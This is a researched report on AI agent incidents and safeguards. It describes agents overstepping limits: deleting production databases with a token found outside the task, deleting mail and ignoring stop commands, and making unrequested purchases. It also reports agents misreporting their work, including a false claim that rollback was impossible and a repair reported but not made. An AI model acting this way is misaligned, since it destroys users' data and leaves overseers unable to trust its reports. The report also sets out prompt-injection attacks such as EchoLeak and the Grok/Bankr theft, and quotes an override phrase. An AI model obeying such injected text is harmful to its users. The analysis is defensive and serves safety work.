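The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, the coding tool whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. A cloud company called Railway hosted the database. According to Crane, this is what happened:

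1. On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product that staff use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
3. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area on Railway that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. To do this it needed a token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
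5. It sent a single command to Railway's API, the channel through which other programs control Railway's services. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. The volume also held PocketOS's recent backups, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that the company could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

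*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API deleted a production volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the details of the task, the credential mismatch and the agent's instructions. His post quotes the command and the agent's later explanation but does not include the full session log.

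### What PocketOS got back

Published accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered, mainly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote his post on Saturday, the company had restored the three-month-old backup, and Railway still could not tell him whether anything newer had survived. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* describes that partial recovery as current. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane and restored the data in about 30 minutes. Both men confirm this in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

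The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports the Sunday recovery but says that a three-month gap remained. Crane had described the same gap on Saturday, so the article probably combined Saturday's gap with Sunday's recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". A full recovery is therefore better supported, although the evidence for it comes from the two companies' own statements.

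Railway had a copy of the deleted data throughout the weekend because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. But Abdelwahab says the deletion also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, which may explain why Crane waited more than 30 hours without an answer.

Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and an old part of the API that deleted data immediately. Railway has since changed that part of the API. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive reported the recovery.

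### Replit, Kiro and a lost television season

The PocketOS deletion closely resembles one from July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. The agent deleted his production database anyway. Vanlightly recounts that it then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got the data back. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* adds that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to make changes, and that it invented 4,000 user records to fill the gap. Galileo is a vendor that benefits from alarming stories, so those two details need better support.

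The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is more disputed. In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for about 13 hours. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* summarises a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources say that engineers let Kiro work on a problem unsupervised and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that an employee's error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the outage and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. It also said that the outage affected only a tool for tracking AWS costs, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

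The two accounts are compatible. The engineer's permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. It is also unclear what happened to the existing checks. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited the engineer's access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, whereas Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards.

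A widely shared story from October 2026 is too poorly supported to count as a third case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company, "not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. An employee's mistake could have involved an AI tool, but nobody has shown that it did. Everyone agrees that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, and editors have to re-edit the whole season for release in 2027.

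### Which safeguards failed

| Safeguard | At PocketOS | What a working version would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Present, but the agent did not follow them | Prevented the deletion |
| Approval prompts | Railway's API had none, and Cursor's protections did not stop the command | Prevented the deletion, if the reviewer recognised the volume |
| Scoped credentials | Absent, because the token covered the whole account | Prevented the deletion, if the token could only edit web addresses |
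| Separated environments | Incomplete, because a token for production was within reach | Prevented the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Present in Railway's dashboard but not in this part of its API | Allowed PocketOS to undo the deletion within 48 hours |
| Independent backups | PocketOS's was three months old, but Railway's was recent | Limited the permanent loss, though not the disruption |

Written instructions are the weakest of these safeguards because they make a forbidden command less likely but do not block it. Like a support bot's system prompt, they can also leave gaps. The PocketOS agent later quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Read strictly, that rule did not cover deleting a volume through Railway's API. A broader rule against guessing did apply, but the agent does not appear to have followed it.

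An approval prompt can block an action only if the reviewer understands what the action will do. The command at PocketOS identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A programmer who saw that string while working in staging might well have assumed it belonged to staging and approved the deletion. The prompt should therefore show the volume's name and the live services that depend on it. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests sending the request to a person by text message or email.

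Approval also has to come before the action, because a person watching the screen is too slow to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that would have averaged more than 450 files a second. Approval prompts don't help when staff turn them off or approve everything. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the Financial Times' sources describe it working without intervention.

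Scoped credentials limit what a token can do. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane's claim is therefore too strong, but Railway's answer doesn't fully address it, because PocketOS needed to limit which actions a token could take as well as where it worked. A token for managing web addresses in the production project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

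PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the agent working in staging could reach a token that worked in both. To separate them properly, the company would have had to run the agent on a machine with no production credentials. If the agent had then sent the same bad command, Railway would have rejected it.

Delayed deletion would probably have helped the most for the least effort. Crane alerted Railway's staff within ten minutes, and the dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. With the same delay in the API, the company would have had a short interruption instead of losing a weekend. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. However, a delay can't restore a record that an agent has overwritten, which requires an earlier version of the data.

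A backup is independent if the credential that can delete the original cannot also delete the copy. PocketOS's recent backups were not independent, but Railway's disaster backups were. So were the copies that the storage service Dropbox held of law professor William Baude's files. Baude asked Claude to correct page numbers in his lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he recovered through Dropbox.

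The age of a backup matters as much as its location. With a nightly copy outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing. Even a perfect backup would not have prevented the 13-hour outage for AWS customers, because restoring a system takes time.

### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this a written confession, and many headlines repeated the word "confession."

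A model writes such an answer the same way it writes any other reply, by producing text that fits its input. Here the input contains the rules, the commands the model has sent, news of the damage and a question from an angry user. The model has no stored record of its motives. Another model that had deleted nothing could write much the same confession if given the same transcript.

Parts of the answer are still useful because they can be checked against the session log. For example, the log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the command. It wouldn't show whether the agent guessed about staging, because the agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. This matters for prevention because clearer labels might help an agent that guesses wrongly but would do little for one that never considers the question. Reasoning that the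 model wrote before the command would be better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, although written reasoning can also be incomplete.

Relying on an agent's account of its own accident is dangerous. If Lemkin had believed Replit's agent when it said a rollback was impossible, he might have given up on data he could still recover. An agent can also report its mistakes accurately. Claude told Baude which files it had deleted, said it had not restored them, and asked whether he could get them back from Dropbox. Neither user could have judged the report's accuracy from its tone, so both had to check the data.

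### Was it the access or the model?

After an accident like this, each company has a reason to blame something that someone else controls. Amazon blamed an employee's permissions, and Railway blamed a customer's agent. Information Age reports that when some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

The PocketOS accident needed both the agent's access and its bad decision. If the agent had not found a token that could delete the volume, the same model could not have deleted it. The database would also have survived if the agent had found the token but stopped to ask Crane about the mismatch. The common view that excessive access causes these accidents, regardless of the model's quality, is therefore wrong about this one.

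The model's behaviour also affected how much access it had. A human contractor who found a token in an unrelated file would probably not use it to delete something without asking, but an agent that meets an obstacle may use any credential it can find, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did with leaked passwords. A company therefore has to treat every credential on the agent's machine as one it has given the agent.

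Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, concludes that lack of access limited a coding agent more than its reasoning did. None of his eight incidents involves an agent deleting a database, so the study cannot show that too much access causes deletions.

Pinto used Claude Code to diagnose faults in a system that sends marketing messages for a large technology company. Five of the eight faults occurred only when several processes used the same data at once, and in all five the agent's first explanation or repair was wrong. Missing information about the live system contributed to all five mistakes, and in four the agent also made a reasoning error. Diagnosing the other three faults required no extra access.

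One of the mixed cases was a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other to release some data. The database had logged a message identifying the processes, but the agent could see only a shortened copy. Unable to identify the cause, it wrote code to retry the operation after a deadlock. That code cancelled unsaved work between attempts and created a new fault, although the agent had described this as safe in a comment. The full message would have helped with the original problem, but the false comment was a separate mistake about how the software worked.

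In another case, the agent proposed six wrong explanations for slow sending before finding the setting responsible, which was in a file it could have read from the start. "Access more than reasoning" is a fairly generous summary, since the agent lacked access in five cases but also made reasoning errors in four of them. Among other limits, Pinto acknowledges that he directed the agent himself and was the only person to classify its errors. Also, about 79% of the model calls went to a cheaper DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the mistakes.

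The study is more useful as an example of how to contain mistakes. Pinto's agent worked without approval prompts on the development machine, but it could not query the production database. It wrote queries for a person to run through a read-only connection. A second developer had to approve every code change. During one incident, the agent began investigating the test environment instead of production, which wasted some time. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, a similar confusion there led to the loss of the company's database.

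These limits slowed the work because each wrong repair had to go through a release process of about 12 minutes before anyone could see that it had failed. Pinto proposes a tool that would let agents inspect the live database without changing it. This is a sensible compromise, because an agent needs to read a great deal to diagnose a fault and almost never needs to delete a volume. Read access is still risky when the database holds customers' personal details, so a company would have to choose which records the tool shows.

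Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and similarly concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. This is an interpretation of the failure reports they sorted, since they did not test the same model under different settings. Their conclusion fits the PocketOS case well, because the same command sent through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to reverse it.

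Better models should make such decisions rarer, but wider use can cancel the gain. Suppose an agent tries to delete something important in one task out of 100,000. If 1,000 companies each give it 200 tasks a day, it will try about twice a day. A model with a tenth of that error rate would still try about once every five days, and ten times as much work would bring the rate back to twice a day. An access token without permission to delete the database blocks every attempt that relies on that token. Restricting access is therefore more dependable than improving the model, even though excessive access was only half of the cause.

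### Faulty code that nobody notices

Unlike a deleted database, which gets attention within minutes, insecure code can run for months without any visible sign of trouble. Suppose the shoe shop asks a coding agent for a page where customers can view their orders. The agent writes a page that takes the order number from the web address and displays the matching record, but doesn't check who is logged in. The shop's tests pass because each test customer sees the right order, but a customer who changes 1001 to 1002 in the web address can see a stranger's name and home address.

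The agent can cause this harm without special access, because the shop's own staff will release the code it writes. Scoped credentials and delayed deletion do not prevent it, since nobody has misused a credential or deleted anything.

Much less is known about how often agents write such code than about how they do it. In *Poll*, Sutter says the problems he regularly hears about from several companies include code with far more vulnerabilities than a junior developer would produce. These reports are a useful warning, but they don't give a rate. To measure one, researchers would need to give agents and programmers the same tasks, have reviewers check the results without knowing who wrote them, and count the flaws that survive the usual tests and reviews. Comparing the number of flaws companies report would be misleading, because a company that looks harder will find more.

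Pinto's study gives 2026 figures for faulty repairs, but not for insecure ones. The agent's first repair worked fully in only two of the eight incidents. In another, it stopped the crashes without fixing their cause, and in the remaining five it failed. These results come from one unusually demanding system and from faults difficult enough to reach production, so they are a poor guide to everyday coding. They do show that a plausible but wrong repair can pass review.

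The same system shows why tests miss such faults. An AI coding agent built the first version, about 241,000 lines of code that the company brought in as a single block in July 2026. Many of that version's defects appeared only with real data and heavy use. By November the tests ran 84% of the lines, but running a line once, on its own, does not reveal what happens when another process changes the same record at the same moment. One fault could have sent customers the same message twice without the usual checks. Pinto has no comparable system written by people, so he cannot say whether they would have written better code than the agent did.

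An agent can also wrongly report that it has finished a task. Shortly before the eight incidents, Pinto's agent reported a repair that it had not made in the code, and it identified the error only in a later turn. A reviewer who read only the report would have thought the bug was fixed.

The shoe shop could catch this fault with one more test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's order. The test takes a few minutes to write, but someone has to think of it. If the same agent writes both the page and its tests, it may leave out both the access check and the test for it.

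## Assistants that read email, browse and act for a user

Unlike a coding agent, which works mostly with files that its user's own company wrote, a personal assistant has to read text from strangers to sort the inbox, look things up on the web, and book or buy what its user asks for. It often has access to her email account and saved payment card. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's message can make such an assistant act against its user's interests. Confirmed losses are still few, and some of the best-known accidents involved no attacker.

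Many people have already granted this access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 consumer survey by the investment firm Menlo, in which 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browser and 20% to their financial accounts. These percentages may cover only people who already use agents.

### What an attacker needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find the user's latest password-reset email and forward it to another address. The assistant may obey this instruction, which is called a prompt injection.

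This theft is possible only if the assistant can see private data, reads content that strangers wrote, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, but the assistant can still fail in other ways.

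| What the user or deployer removes | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | There is nothing worth stealing | The assistant can spend money or give a false summary |
| Strangers' content | The attacker cannot reach the model | The assistant can make its own mistakes |
| Ways to send information out | The data stays where it is | The assistant can mislead its user or delete her files |

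Of the three, strangers' content is the hardest to give up, because an email assistant that ignored new correspondents would miss much of what matters. Blocking every route by which data could leave is also hard. An assistant that can't send messages may still be able to load an image or offer a link, and Willison points out that either can carry stolen information. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes how Meta's security researchers developed the idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three.

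A cautious user could follow that rule by using two assistants, one that reads her mail but cannot send anything and another that browses the web without access to her accounts. This would be somewhat less convenient, because neither could both read an invitation and book the train.

The three conditions describe data theft. Stealing money requires less, because an attacker who can get an assistant with a payment card to read their text does not need to learn any secrets.

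### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. In 2025 it had a flaw, called EchoLeak, that met all three conditions. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about her work, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the outsider.

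Reports call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that she did have to use Copilot.

The security startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, after about three months studying how Copilot worked, and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the completed fix to May and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss said that the repair took five months, which was rather long, partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them (Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents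 being hacked*).

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure what an attacker could have done.

Nobody has documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and GCVE's (2025) copy of the vulnerability record shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". Kumar and colleagues therefore class EchoLeak as a demonstrated weakness, although the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it a "real-world" exploit. Microsoft was well placed to look for signs of an attack because Copilot runs on its servers. A victim would have had more difficulty, since the email could also tell Copilot to conceal where its instructions had come from.

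Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws by closing the route that carried the data out. Microsoft's fix seems to have relied partly on this. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft strips certain links and images from outside messages and lets customers keep outside email away from Copilot in some settings. These measures help, but the model can still treat a stranger's instruction as the user's.

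Similar flaws have therefore kept appearing. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature leak information from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have noticed. In 2026, Cato AI Labs found three more ways to extract data through Copilot (TechRadar, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft patched all three, and again there was no evidence that criminals had used them.

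Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either a model that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data or strict controls in the software around the model. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Attempts on the open web

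If attackers were planting such instructions widely, some should appear on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. All the injections were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

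Few of these injections were attempts to steal. Site operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. The most common template in this larger set was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

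Google scanned the same public archive and found a similar mixture: pranks, advertising and a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase may have started from a low base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same wording on several websites, which suggested to them that some attackers were sharing tools. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

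These scans search for known phrases, so they are good at finding clumsy attacks. They may miss carefully worded ones, such as the email in the EchoLeak demonstration, which was written specifically to get past a filter. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media. The scans show that injection on public pages is rare and mostly crude, but they provide little evidence about injection in email.

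Some evidence suggests that criminals are targeting assistants. The security company Zscaler found a website, disguised as a download page for programmers, with instructions for visiting agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler linked the site's creator to ten collections of code for similar sites. The creator's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested, so it is unclear whether the trick ever worked on a real user.

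In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that targeted both the recipient and her AI assistant. It combined a conventional lure for the recipient with hidden text that could make the assistant call the message legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how common these emails were (Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

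### Confirmed losses

The clearest loss involved Grok and Bankr, a tool that lets people trade cryptocurrency by typing instructions in plain language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. In early May 2026, an attacker got Grok to post a reply containing a transfer command. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order and sent away tokens worth about $200,000.

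According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, Bankr's developer said 80% of the stolen money came back. An earlier version of Bankr had refused commands from Grok's replies, but nobody had carried that block into the latest version. A regression test for the block would have found that it was missing. The attacker needed no private data, only a way to get text to an agent that controlled money.

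Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and Bankr promised to refund everyone. The cause is uncertain. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed prompt injection, but one victim saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Bankr warned users to check for malware.

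AgentWiki describes a third case, in which the same weakness led to a real attack on the coding tool Cline. Someone hid an instruction in the title of a public bug report, and an AI system that sorted the reports followed it. The attacker eventually stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. AgentWiki is a weak source for these details, and the victim was a software project, not someone with a personal assistant.

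Two of the three cases involve cryptocurrency, probably because transfers are public and hard to reverse, which makes theft both attractive and easy to see. Someone whose assistant quietly forwarded a medical letter might never find out. The number of confirmed losses is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

### When a low success rate is still too high

Models resist most of the prompt injections on the web. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article.

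Summarising a page is a mild test because the model has no tools to misuse. Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a means of payment in a sealed environment, then tested 26 models on its fake download page. Four (15%) paid: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentage is the share of models that paid, not the chance of success per visit.

Even a 1% success rate per attempt would not protect a user from a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a 0.2% success rate, it is about 18%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that reliably rejects one message will probably reject an exact copy, but an attacker can reword the message. Cato's researchers found that Copilot refused a blunt version of their instruction but followed a rephrased one.

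An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs has an even easier task. If he sends one message to 100,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, he can expect 200 successes, and he loses almost nothing when the others fail. This is why Willison is unimpressed by filters said to catch 95% of attacks. Such a filter lets through 50 of every 1,000 malicious messages, and attackers can reuse the wordings that get through.

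These calculations also use rates for mostly crude injections. Skilled researchers do better, at least when they can study one product for weeks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

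Detecting an attack does not help much if the warning comes late. Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail, by sending an email that got the agent to run hidden code. Manus alerted its owner to the suspicious message only after the code had run. The company has since fixed the flaw.

### Accidents with no attacker

An assistant can also misuse its access without being told to. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs. By his own account, it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, when he had only wanted to know the price. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the safeguard that failed here is also meant to prevent larger unwanted payments.

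A year later, OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. She wrote on X that she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one it started deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

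Yue says the software lost her instruction when it condensed the earlier conversation to make room for her large, real inbox. That is plausible, but it would not explain why the agent also did not follow the later commands. Her instruction to wait was only a written rule, like the ones the PocketOS agent broke. If the agent had not had permission to delete mail, losing that instruction would have been harmless. A stop button that shuts down the program would also have been more reliable than a message asking the model to stop.

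In the third case, the person harmed had never used the agent. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the open-source charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh wrote on his own blog that it had researched his past work and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. An anonymous person claiming to be the agent's operator later denied ordering the attack. Outsiders cannot easily check that denial, so a person may have encouraged the post more than it seems.

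All three accounts are first-hand, and Shambaugh's is the easiest to corroborate because the agent's attack was public. They also come from people with an audience. A user without an audience who loses a few emails or overpays for groceries may tell only the company.

The risk also grows when several agents share resources. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack. The agents involved had shared one cloud computer. Access to private data and a way to post it were enough to cause the leak, without a message from an outsider. InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, could not have caught any of these failures because it only tests failures that an attacker triggers.

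### Asking the user first

The obvious remedy is to make the assistant ask before it acts. A working confirmation prompt would have stopped the egg purchase, and it can also stop attacks. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contains hidden instructions for an assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommends that a person approve all such changes.

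A confirmation prompt doesn't help, however, when the harmful step doesn't look like an action. With EchoLeak, the information would have left while Copilot was displaying an ordinary answer, so nothing would have triggered a request for approval. A prompt can also mislead the user. If the assistant has read a malicious invoice and then describes the payment in its own words, the user may be approving a description shaped by the attacker. It is safer for ordinary software to show the amount and the recipient's account directly from the transaction.

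Users can also develop approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Suppose an assistant asks for permission 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user will see about one harmful request a year among almost 11,000 harmless ones, and is likely to miss it after getting used to approving everything without looking.

Research on earlier kinds of automation supports this concern. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people assigned to check a system's recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny, and others showing that the better a system performs, the less prepared a person is to take over when it fails. This suggests that approval prompts could become less effective as an assistant becomes more reliable. Incident records can't yet show how large the effect is for agents. Among the cases Kumar and colleagues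 collected in which a generative AI agent acted, only two approval-gated systems were involved in an observed attack or an accident, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Some developers are moving away from constant prompts. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. This mode lets the agent proceed without asking about every step. He reads the change as a sign of great confidence in the feature. Fewer prompts may well be safer if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter, but the software has to recognise those actions, which Operator failed to do when it didn't ask about the eggs.

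The best compromise for a personal assistant is probably to ask for approval only before actions that are damaging or hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or sending private files outside the user's contacts. Other limits can cover the rest without interrupting the user. For example, deleted mail can stay in a recoverable folder for a month, and a bank can cap what the assistant spends. The cap should apply to the monthly total as well as to each payment, because a limit on single payments alone would let an assistant pay a small fee many times. Zscaler suspects that the fake download site asked for only a few dollars because agents' spending limits would usually allow it.

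## What incident records show and what they miss

Several groups collect accounts of AI failures in public databases. These databases are more useful for learning what forms failures take than for measuring how often chatbots and agents fail, because their totals depend too heavily on who noticed a failure and chose to publish it.

### How an event gets into a database

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the three main general collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, and AIID runs a leaderboard to encourage them. The OECD's monitor scans news reports. If the shoe shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, the error enters a database only if someone submits a report or gets a journalist to cover it, and for most such errors neither would happen.

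The collections also differ in what they include. AIID accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records with "agent" in the title, only six events appeared in both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that the collections over-represent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on the media.

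Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a rising count is hard to interpret. A count combines three quantities:

recorded harms = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. If three times as many people had confided such thoughts to chatbots in 2025, and each case had been twice as likely to be recorded, the count would have risen sixfold without any change in how the chatbots behaved.

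Of the 12 records, six concern individual people, three describe safety tests, and three combine many cases, one of which is based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Together, the records cover an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, so the number of records does not show the number of harms.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends, because the share of harms that gets recorded cancels out if it stays the same from year to year. That is sensible when attention to a subject is stable, but lawsuits drew so much attention to chatbots and suicide in 2025 that the share probably changed. Their method lets an analyst call such a trend unclassifiable.

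### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for agents and related systems. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. This left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A record may cover one deleted inbox or a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

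The registry distinguishes between harm that a real party suffered and weaknesses that someone only demonstrated. It also groups records by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Flaw or threat reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
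| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Overall, 184 records (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage mostly reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws. If they had reported another 200 harmless flaws, the share would have fallen to 27% without making any agent safer. Accidents that hurt nobody are unlikely to be published, so the 95% figure for failures with no adversary does not mean that 95% of accidents cause harm.

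A single source can change the share of records that involve realised harm. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. One independent security research website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Without that website the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

The paper discloses that its authors' employer sells agent-security products, which gives the company an interest in making agents look dangerous. One person made or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking them. The paper repeatedly warns against reading its figures as failure rates, but an independent team might still have collected or labelled the cases differently.

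### Why autonomous agents look so much worse

Of those 336 records, 8% of the ones about assistants and 54% of the ones about fully autonomous systems involve realised harm. A reader could easily conclude that autonomy makes an agent several times more dangerous.

The labels describe how independently the system acted during the incident. EchoLeak counts as an assistant case because the employee had to ask Copilot something before the attack could work. The Replit deletion is semi-autonomous because the agent ran several commands without approval but within a task its user had set. A bot that chooses and publishes posts without human review is fully autonomous.

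The records show a different pattern when split by source. In the table below, "attacks and accidents" combines attacks in real use with failures that had no adversary.

| Autonomy | Harm in attacks and accidents | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Asks for approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
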